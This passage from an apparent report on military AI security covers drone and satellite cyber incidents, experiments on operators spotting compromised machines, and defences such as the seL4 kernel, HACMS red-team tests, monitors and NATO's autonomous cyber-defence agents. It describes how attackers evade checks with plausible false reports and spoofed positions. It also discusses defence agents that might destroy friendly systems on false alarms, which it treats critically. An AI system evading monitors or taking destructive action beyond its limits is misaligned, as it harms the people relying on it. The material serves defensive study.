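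The fighters could see which buildings and roads the drones were watching. A senior official said there was no evidence that the fighters had jammed the signals or taken control of a drone. The case compromised only confidentiality, and it affected no known AI function because remote pilots flew the drones.

The laptops show that militants had the video, but the conclusion that groups trained and funded by Iran were regularly intercepting and sharing it came from unnamed officials. The military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but assumed that its enemies couldn't exploit it. Fixing it was slow because encryption had to work on at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations.

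### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage modems. They then sent genuine management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Most active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network went offline, as did many elsewhere in Europe.

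The attackers left the satellite alone and sent commands from inside the trusted management network, so they didn't need to forge any. Checking the sender's identity would not have stopped them, just as it would not stop a captured drone with valid keys. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often faster.

Viasat does not name an attacker in its report. Governments attributed the attack, including Canada's, which assessed that the Russian military was responsible, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022).

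The Viasat hack probably had a smaller military effect than early reports suggested. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that satellite links were only a backup for the armed forces, which relied mainly on land lines and could still coordinate. Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* includes the objection that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once their radios were jammed. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too little Viasat equipment for the hack to have a huge effect. EuRepoC (2023), a research project that tracks cyber incidents, also concluded that the effect on the military and police was limited.

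Ordinary jamming may have done more harm. Zero Day cites a Washington Post report in which a Ukrainian tank brigade's commander said communications had at times been "completely paralyzed", so commanders had to travel to their troops to give orders.

There is no report that the Viasat attack affected an AI function, but the attack did show the value of machines that can run on their own. In central Europe, 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating power in automatic mode, according to a company statement published by evwind.es.

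### Infamous Chisel

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had blocked an attempt by Russian military intelligence to enter the Ukrainian armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The SBU said the attackers had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malware. This is the clearest public example of an enemy trying to exploit captured devices that belonged to a military network.

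On 31 August, British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies published a joint analysis of the malware. NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023) reports that it searched infected Android devices for files, including data from Ukrainian military applications, and sent them to the attackers at regular intervals. It also scanned other devices on the same network, which could have helped the attackers spread to them.

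The SBU and the five countries' agencies linked the operation to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. Their agreement is stronger evidence than an accusation from the victim alone, though the five countries are all partners of Ukraine and may have relied on some of the same evidence.

Accounts differ on how far the operation succeeded. The SBU said it had stopped the operation in the planning phase, according to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*, but the joint analysis says that Sandworm had used the malware in a campaign. Illia Vitiuk, the SBU's head of cybersecurity, told NPR that the attackers might have obtained information about perhaps "hundreds" of devices. The attackers probably stole some data from individual devices without getting full access to the wider system, but the evidence that they didn't get full access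 comes mainly from the SBU.

They may have got no further partly because the Ukrainian platforms restrict what each user can open. Vitiuk told NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023) that someone with a stolen device or password would probably see only what its owner could. Some of the malware also collected the settings of Starlink satellite terminals, which could help Russia locate the units using them.

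The operation aimed to steal information, and the accounts contain no mention of altered data or affected AI functions. The same access could do more harm on a platform that passes reports from tablets to a model, because the enemy could add false sightings under a real soldier's name.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent loss of links came from a supplier, not an enemy attack. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Starlink accounts that Ukrainian forces used. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that troops under the 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions. Commanders elsewhere reported losing drones, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026). Ukraine's drone operations rely mainly on Starshield, the military version of Starlink.

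Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX restricted the service without warning at the request of the White House. A summary in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) called the reason unclear. Encryption and authentication could not have helped, because the company that ran the link had restricted it. These reports concern lost control and communication, not an AI function.

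In November 2026, hackers breached Cloud One, a US Air Force cloud platform, according to Militarnyi's *USA* (2026), which cites Reuters. The platform hosts systems that process air-defence radar data and track ammunition. It is a more worrying target than a satellite modem because false radar data could mislead every system that receives it. But the breach doesn't by itself show that the hackers read or changed radar data or affected an AI function, or who they were.

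Jamming remains the everyday threat. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes an intense contest in Ukraine over the radio frequencies that drones use. One response is to control the drone through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, but its length limits the drone's range and it can snag or break. The contest has also encouraged the use of onboard vision software that can follow a target after the radio link fails. Jamming forces those drones to rely on their AI function but doesn't damage it.

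### What should a machine do when its link fails?

Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that armed forces should take it as a given that communications will fail in places. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quotes the remark. Each machine therefore needs a rule for what to do without a link, and an enemy who learns the rule can trigger it by jamming:

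| Rule when the link fails | What the enemy can gain by jamming |
|---|---|
| Return to base | Clears the area of drones |
| Land | May capture a working drone and its keys |
| Continue with the last orders | Prevents the operator from correcting or recalling the drone |
| Choose new actions alone | Removes human checks on the model's mistakes |

Suppose a drone's vision model misidentifies 5 of every 100 vehicles, and an operator watching the video catches 4 of those 5 mistakes. Jamming the video link removes the operator's check, so the uncaught errors rise from one to five even though the model hasn't changed. A drone that turns back whenever it loses the link avoids those errors, but it also stops reporting on the bridge.

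What a drone should do when it loses its link depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A reconnaissance drone can reasonably keep filming and store the video until the link returns, because people can review it later. If a drone fires a weapon by mistake, it can't undo the harm. Armies can set different rules for filming and firing on the same drone, and can make orders expire so that it doesn't act on information that is hours old.

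A more independent drone exchanges fewer messages that an enemy can block or use to locate it. But it must carry more maps, stored reports and software, which the enemy may recover if the drone crashes. It also receives fewer warnings from other drones that could reveal its mistakes.

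## Do the people working with a compromised machine notice, and what do they do?

An operator may notice that a machine's report is wrong even if no software raises an alarm. But they may mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, or trust the machine and act on the false report. Researchers have run only a few experiments, mostly with small groups, in which people worked with a machine under simulated attack. More studies have measured how far people trust machine advice when no attacker is involved.

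### Officers with an attack detector

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), Gay, Horowitz and colleagues tested 32 Air Force officers. Each officer operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. A program called Sentinel alerted the officer when it detected a cyber attack. In some scenarios Sentinel missed an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm. The researchers judged each response by how desirable the decision was and how long it took.

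When Sentinel missed an attack, the researchers classed 21.9 percent of the responses as over-reliance and 17.2 percent as less desirable. After false alarms, they classed 95.3 percent of the responses as highly desirable.

These percentages match 14, 11 and 61 responses out of 64, which would mean each officer saw two scenarios of each kind. If the first two categories don't overlap, the officers avoided both errors in about 61 percent of their responses to missed attacks. With so few responses, the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be from 13 to 33 percent.

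The researchers also measured the officers' suspicion, using a 2014 theory by Philip Bobko and colleagues. In this theory, suspicion combines uncertainty, a belief that someone may intend harm, and extra mental effort to work out what is going on. An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with a real attack did. Their suspicion also rose when Sentinel missed an attack. They looked for more information and took longer to respond. Many of them therefore seem to have noticed that something was wrong without Sentinel's help, but their decisions varied widely.

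*Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay's 2017 dissertation from the same project, suggests why the officers handled false alarms so well. Alerts prompted them to search more widely for information, and what they found could then make them suspicious. After a false alarm there was no attack to find, so they could carry on with the mission.

More suspicious officers performed worse overall, but this doesn't prove that suspicion harms performance. A missed attack is a harder problem than a false alarm, so it could both raise suspicion and lower performance. The link between suspicion and speed is also unclear. Gay reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious officers responded faster. The 2019 paper, however, describes them as slower when Sentinel missed an attack.

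### Drone teams with a hijacked pilot

*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes an experiment in which 22 teams each flew ten simulated 40-minute reconnaissance missions. Two students in each team worked as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a trained experimenter in another room. The team communicated only by text. The navigator sent the route, the pilot flew it, and the photographer agreed on the drone's settings with the pilot and photographed the targets.

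The experimenters caused failures during the missions. In a display failure, one team member lost information such as airspeed and altitude, and the others had to supply it. In a pilot failure, the supposed AI misunderstood the route or flew on before the photographer had taken a picture, and the team had to repeat the instruction or send the drone back.

The cyber attack came once, in the last 20 minutes of the tenth mission. The hijacked pilot gave the team false information about the drone's destination and flew it towards enemy territory. To overcome the attack, the team had to contact an intelligence officer, played by another experimenter.

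The teams coped worse with the attack than with display failures or pilot failures. Over the ten missions, they got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming pilot failures. In the last mission, one high-performing team exchanged more messages during the attack and each failure, and overcame them all. A low-performing team overcame only the display failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the attack.

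In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the same teams handled display failures better than pilot failures. Display failures were more obvious, the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to identify, and the students may have trusted the AI too much and themselves too little. These reasons could also apply to the attack, which the pilot's ordinary limitations may have helped to hide. Even in normal missions the pilot never confirmed that it had understood a message, so its silence after a correction did not show that anything was wrong.

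There is some evidence that the teams reacted to trouble in the tenth and last mission. Lematta counted messages that broke from the usual routine by having new content, a new sender or a new recipient. The average rose from 32 in the ninth mission to 45 in the tenth. But the tenth mission also had a heavier workload and two other failures, so the attack may not have caused the increase.

The teams may also have done poorly against the attack because they lacked practice. They faced display and pilot failures repeatedly but the attack only once, and it was the only problem that required help from outside the team. If lack of practice was the cause, armies could partly fix it by rehearsing attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether trained soldiers would have done better than students.

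### Checking a drone's position by eye

People do fairly well when software asks them to check a specific report against independent evidence. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, had 36 people supervise a fleet of simulated drones whose GPS positions might be false. At random moments, the software asked them to compare a drone's camera view with the map and say whether the reported position was right. They made 641 attempts:

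| What people compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Together, these figures give an error rate of about 17 percent, including both missed attacks and false suspicions. False suspicions can be harmful. *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on the same simulator in which people detected hacked drones with over 80 percent success in 65 percent of sessions. However, 17 percent of the participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged whether it had been hacked.

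The method works because the camera shows where the drone really is, while the attacker has changed only its reported position. An attacker who can also replace the video can make it match the false position. Road patterns are little help over open water or desert. Elfar and colleagues therefore designed software that plans the drone's route and chooses when to ask for a check, so that the view is likely to be distinctive and the operator doesn't get too many requests.

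These results don't show how often operators would think to make the comparison without being asked. Someone who sees a strange reading may look for an ordinary fault first. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem with 30 student pilots. In one scenario, the displayed airspeed dropped to zero shortly after take-off. The researchers expected pilots to suspect the engine at first, and to realise their mistake only if they checked that it was running normally. In another scenario, the main display guided pilots to the wrong airport, while the map on a second screen still showed their true path.

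Before the flights, the students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6 on average. The most experienced students were the most confident, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. An earlier study of professional pilots found an average of 5.59. Experience may help pilots notice a discrepancy, but it may also increase their trust in the instrument an attacker is spoofing.

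### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose an enemy attacks 1 percent of missions. The detector raises an alarm on 95 percent of attacked missions and on 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 missions, there are 100 attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 missions. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

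95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16

or 16 percent. Improving the detector helps much more if the improvement reduces false alarms:

| Missions attacked | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

The officers' good response to false alarms may not carry over to the field, because real attacks are probably much rarer than attacks in an experiment. Judging by the numbers in Gay and colleagues' study, half the scenarios contained an attack and about half the alerts were genuine, so an officer who checked every alert would find an attack about every second time. With the detector in the example, the officer would find one in about every six checks.

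In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. An operator who did this with the example detector would respond to 16 percent of alarms, and so act on only about 15 percent of attacks. The operators who ignored an intrusion alarm that was always red showed an extreme form of this behaviour.

A second check that relies on different evidence makes an alarm much more useful. Suppose an operator responds to an alarm by comparing the camera view with the map, and is right 83 percent of the time whether or not there is an attack. The probability of an attack rises from 16 to 48 percent if the two don't match, and falls to about 4 percent if they do. A 48 percent chance is enough to justify holding the convoy while someone looks again.

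The absence of an alarm can also mislead. With the example detector, about 1 in 1,900 missions without an alarm is under attack if the enemy's attacks resemble those in the tests. If the enemy has studied the detector and can avoid it 80 percent of the time, the figure is about 1 in 120, barely better than the 1 in 100 the operator would assume without a detector.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much or too little?

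Automation bias would make an attacker's work easier. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and either error can lead to deaths. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that their systems had wrongly classified as missiles.

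Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The researchers measured automation bias using easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

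The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent, but these rounds include ones in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The two groups had almost the same measured rate of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. Many of the people counted as rejecting good advice probably already had the right answer, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who didn't switch to correct advice. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, about as many as the design would produce if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer agreed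 with the AI. Since cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, that must have happened often. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). The civilians made almost no distinction between the two. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But it could be a weakness in an attack, because a compromised system keeps its reputation for having passed its tests.

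The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference between them. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Those errors matter when an attack hides a report by lowering its rank.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers tested a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and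 it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

These results contradict the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The Australian Army Research Centre ran simulations in which people had to make decisions about lethal force, and similarly found that researchers can't assume people will always give weight to a decision-support system's data.

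A reader commenting on Schneier's post objected that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The reader quoted the Israeli study's passage on reports that operators of Lavender, Israel's targeting system, had approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such rapid approvals are probably wrong. Without records of how long operators took and what they checked, outsiders can't settle the dispute. The experiments are still better evidence than the general assumption, but they tested people on a limited number of cases, not on a long list during a war.

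Neither Kahn and colleagues' results nor the Israeli ones show how people handle deliberately corrupted advice. In the aircraft task, the wrong advice was random, and a careful person could see that it didn't fit the picture. An enemy would choose an error that fits what the operator already expects and try to remove the evidence against it. The Israeli study compared information from software with information from people. A general preference for human sources doesn't show that someone can tell a sound recommendation from a corrupted one, and it would offer no protection if the human officers had taken their information from the same compromised database.

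### Misleading explanations

Many systems explain their recommendations, partly so that people can decide whether to trust them. An attacker who can edit the explanation may be able to make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When AI Persuades* with 205 people, none of them recruited for specialist knowledge. Each person saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had persuasive explanations written by a language model. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and indicated why.

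About 65 percent of the ratings relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases, people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the difference was much larger:

| Ratings | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
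| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. The most persuasive explanations generally used a neutral tone and cited statistics or sources, while flattery and emotional language usually worked less well. A false military report could easily use the same neutral, sourced style, because genuine reports are normally written that way.

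The near-equal scores of 4.53 and 4.59 exaggerate how badly people did overall. Anyone who knew an answer was wrong would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, so the other group is mostly people who couldn't tell. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones by about 0.37 points, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

The experiment also can't show how much the persuasive wording added, because Fan and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, not persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer. They measured trust rather than decisions, and they note that trained professionals might respond differently. Age may matter for armies, which give many operating jobs to young people. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while those aged 45 to 64 trusted them about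 0.6 points less.

More detail closed the gap between software and human sources in the Israeli study, but detail helps only if it is true. Detail written by an attacker may remove a justified doubt. An explanation is therefore more useful if it leads the operator to evidence they can check themselves, such as the original video. Fan and colleagues similarly propose that software check the figures and citations in an explanation and mark those it can't verify.

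### Do frequent errors destroy the trust an attacker needs?

An attacker who deceives people too often may lose the ability to deceive them. Suppose an operator has a 20 percent chance of catching each false report, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one is 67 percent after five false reports and 89 percent after ten. After catching one, the operator may start checking everything the machine reports. An attacker therefore has a reason to save false reports for when they matter most.

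Participants in Fan and colleagues' study reported less trust after longer runs of detected errors, but this may reflect differences between people rather than errors destroying trust. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after participants had detected one wrong answer and close to 2 after they had detected ten in a row. The researchers counted a wrong answer as "detected" if a participant rated it from 1 to 3, so people who give low ratings to everything will have the longest runs of detections and will probably give the next answer a low rating too.

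The overall trend is better evidence, and it shows a much smaller loss of trust. Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong had no measurable effect on trust in the next one. The participants apparently never learned which answers were wrong, so they had little reason to change their minds. Errors can destroy trust only if people discover them, and in war people may not discover that a report was false until long after they have acted on it, if at all.

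An attacker may find it easier to deceive operators through a reliable machine than through an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators have little reason to check a system that has been right for months, so they are more likely to believe one false report at the decisive moment. Armies can make operators practise with a version that sometimes gives false reports, without making the real system less reliable.

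An attacker may also want to destroy trust. If a drone makes a few obvious errors, its operator may ignore its correct warning about vehicles at the bridge. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some participants lost healthy or hacked drones by misjudging them, showing that wrong suspicions also lead directly to losses. Operators therefore need a way to find out which reports are false, because general advice to be more suspicious could help an attacker who wants them to abandon the machine.

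### Is a human in the loop a sufficient safeguard?

A human "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine carries it out, while one "on the loop" only supervises and can intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, argues that on-the-loop supervision collapses under realistic conditions because automation bias and lack of time turn it into rubber-stamping. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, more cautiously warns that judgement may become "increasingly procedural" when machines produce recommendations faster than people can question them.

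The experiments don't support the strongest version of ARI's claim, because the participants don't appear to have been rubber-stamping. The Air Force officers avoided over-reliance in most of their responses to missed attacks, and the cadets rejected most of the AI's wrong advice. People comparing a camera view with a map were right more than four times out of five.

However, the participants had something to check and time to check it. A large number of targets can leave too little time. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If checking one target properly takes two hours, the traditional process requires 200 hours of checking a year. The AI system requires 100 hours a day, which would occupy 12 or 13 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that assigns two people to the job still has a human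 in the loop, but each of them has less than 20 minutes per target.

Giving operators more time to check doesn't help if all their evidence comes from the compromised system. If the map, the summary and the explanation all draw on the same false drone report, they will agree however long an operator studies them. Opening the original video may reveal the mistake in seconds, provided the intruder hasn't changed the video too. A second officer who approves the decision after looking at the same screen adds very little protection.

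Human approval can make a false report more convincing. Once an analyst has accepted it, people who receive it later may assume that the analyst checked it against other evidence. Staff at the next headquarters see a person's name on the report and have less reason to watch the video it is based on.

People can still make these systems safer. An operator can telephone a unit near the bridge, remember that the road flooded yesterday or decide to check a surprising order. Automated detectors also miss attacks, and the officers became suspicious of some that Sentinel had missed. Human approval is worth keeping for any action that can't be undone, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Its protection depends on whether the person has independent evidence, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse.

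An army can measure that protection by planting harmless false reports in its exercises and counting how many its staff catch. Airport security uses similar software, which adds images of weapons to X-ray scans and then displays a message to the screener that they were fake. This could also help with rare alarms, because operators who regularly find planted errors have a reason to keep looking. In live operations, though, a planted report could cause the mistake it was meant to prevent, so the software would have to remove it before anyone acted on it.

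## How can a system keep working after it has been compromised?

Some attacks will get past both a system's defences and the people monitoring it. Engineers therefore also try to limit what an intruder can reach from any one point, so that the rest of the system can keep working. To do this, they have to design each part as if another were already compromised.

### Separation and minimal permissions

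If all of a drone's software runs as one program, a flaw in the code that reads camera images can give an intruder control of the motors. Separation puts flight control, navigation, image recognition and communications in different compartments, each with its own memory. Minimal permissions then restrict each compartment to what its job requires. The image software on the drone watching the bridge needs to read the camera and pass on labels such as "two armoured vehicles". It doesn't need to control the motors or read the radio's encryption keys, so an intruder who takes it over shouldn't be able to do either.

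Weapons need the strictest separation. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) suggests physically separating lethal functions from any software that learns, and leaving them to a person or to conventional software. A compromised model then can't fire a weapon, though it can still recommend the wrong target to someone who can.

Compartments on the same computer rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program can use. Ordinary kernels contain millions of lines of code, and one serious mistake in that code can open every compartment.

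### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a kernel of only about 10,000 lines, short enough for its developers to prove it correct. They wrote an exact mathematical description of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code never does anything else, with a computer checking each step. This is called formal verification. It covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

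A program running on the seL4 kernel can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel manages and the program cannot forge. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two guarantees that seL4's developers proved. A program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, or change data that the policy doesn't let it change, even if an intruder controls the program.

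According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), seL4 took about two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code. Verifying all of a drone's software this way is therefore impractical, but the kernel is worth the effort because every compartment depends on it. seL4 is slightly slower than an unverified kernel, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206 to pass a message between programs.

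### The HACMS tests

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested this approach on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. First, a red team spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. It could take over the quadcopter in flight, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

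The researchers then rebuilt the software in three phases of 18 months each. In the first, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's code and proved that it would reject any malformed or unauthenticated command. The red team was given the new source code and another six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

In a harder test during the second phase, the researchers divided the aircraft's mission computer into two compartments on top of seL4. One held the security-critical software, and the other the ordinary Linux operating system with unverified camera software. They gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks, the red team had not escaped that compartment or disrupted either aircraft's flight. When it attacked from inside the quadcopter in mid-air, it destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying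 normally.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. Boeing's own engineers had done most of the work, which suggests that manufacturers can protect existing aircraft without employing many verification specialists. They first ran the old software inside a single compartment, then split it across several, and then rewrote the most critical parts.

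These are strong results because the red team had more help than a real enemy would usually get. However, the published accounts come from the programme's managers and the kernel's developers. The tests also defined success as safe flight, and a reconnaissance drone that loses its camera software can still fly home but can't watch its target.

In 2025, DARPA was still pushing the armed forces to adopt its tools more widely (Albon, 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*). DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists several follow-up programmes, including one on compartments and privileges.

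### What the proof leaves uncovered

A proof applies only if its assumptions are true. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access, which excludes an enemy who captures a drone. It also left out jamming. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover timing channels, through which a program can leak information by how long its operations take. Klein and colleagues add that no theorem covers the security of the whole aircraft, so part of the argument for its security is still informal.

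Gaps in what a proof covers can leave bugs in a system. The developer of CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, proved part of it correct. Researchers later found bugs in an unproved part and in its description of the hardware. They found none in the verified part, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

Learned components are harder to prove correct, because a proof requires an exact definition of correct behaviour. Developers can write one for a kernel, but nobody knows how to write one for recognising an armoured vehicle in an image.

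A verified kernel can therefore stop a compromised vision model from steering the drone, but it can't ensure that the model's reports are true. Klein and colleagues write that an intruder in the camera compartment could still send incorrect data to the software managing the mission, which must check what it receives. Such a check can reject a report of a truck moving at 900 kilometres per hour, but not a plausible false report of "two farm trucks". Because a reconnaissance drone's main product is its reports, plausible false reports are the most useful kind of deception for an attacker, and they remain possible.

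### Monitoring, fallback modes and recovery

A monitor is a program that watches for behaviour outside set limits and can switch the system to a simpler fallback mode. In its third phase, HACMS added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. The geofence works the same way whether an attack or an ordinary bug caused the problem. In the final demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

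A geofence whose code has been proved correct can still fail if its position data is wrong. If a satellite signal is spoofed, the drone may cross the boundary while the geofence registers it as inside. Fallback modes work best when they need less information than the mode they replace. For example, a drone with a suspect vision model could stop labelling vehicles and send the operator plain video, and one with suspect navigation could climb and circle until another source confirms its position.

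Recovery means returning the system to a known good state, usually by reinstalling software from a protected copy. The copy has to be older than the break-in, which is hard to ensure if intruders go unnoticed for months, as they did in the SolarWinds attack. Reinstalling the software also brings back the flaw that let the intruder in, unless someone has fixed it, and any keys the intruder might have copied need replacing. Restoring a database is even harder, because returning it to yesterday's version removes every genuine sighting added since then along with the forged one.

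### NATO's proposal for autonomous cyber-defence agents

In most organisations, specialists at a security centre watch for intrusions and respond remotely. In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) expect this to continue for office networks but not for vehicles and weapons in combat. The enemy may jam a vehicle's radio, or the vehicle may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Even with a working link, the specialists may respond too slowly. Drones have no crew to fight malware, and the crews of other vehicles rarely have the time or skill to do it.

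A NATO research group therefore proposed putting a defensive program, called an agent, on the vehicle itself. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes how it would work. The agent collects data about the vehicle's computers and compares it with learned patterns to look for signs of an attack. It then draws up possible responses, predicts their effects and selects one that fits its goals and rules. After acting, it checks the result and adjusts. It can also learn from experience and cooperate with other agents when communications allow.

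In one example, an infected maintenance computer passes malware to a parked vehicle. The malware probes the vehicle's network for other systems, and an agent detects this and warns the other agents. The malware still changes a file in the battle management system, which crews use to share orders and positions. A second agent detects that the change was made outside scheduled maintenance. By the time the malware tries to take over the radio, the agent there is blocking all changes. The agents then isolate their systems and begin recovery. This example is an illustration rather than an experimental result, and even in it the agents contain the attack only after it has spread to a second system.

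The agent may delete or quarantine software, so it could damage the vehicle it protects. Kott, Théron and colleagues accept that the agent might "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, but argue that commanders must weigh this against the deaths and destruction an attack could cause. That is reasonable when an attack is certain. But if only 16 percent of alarms are correct, as with the detector in the earlier example, an agent that acted on every alarm would shut down about five healthy systems for each compromised one. An enemy could also plant signs of an infection so that the agent disables the vehicle's navigation.

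Theron and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a human supervisor before acting, or switch to a fail-safe mode. The supervisor may be out of reach in the situations the agent is meant for, so the agent needs limits that work without a communications link. For instance, it could be allowed to block a suspicious message, but never to shut down flight control in the air. The agent also needs its own compartment, because malware in the same compartment may be able to change what the agent detects.

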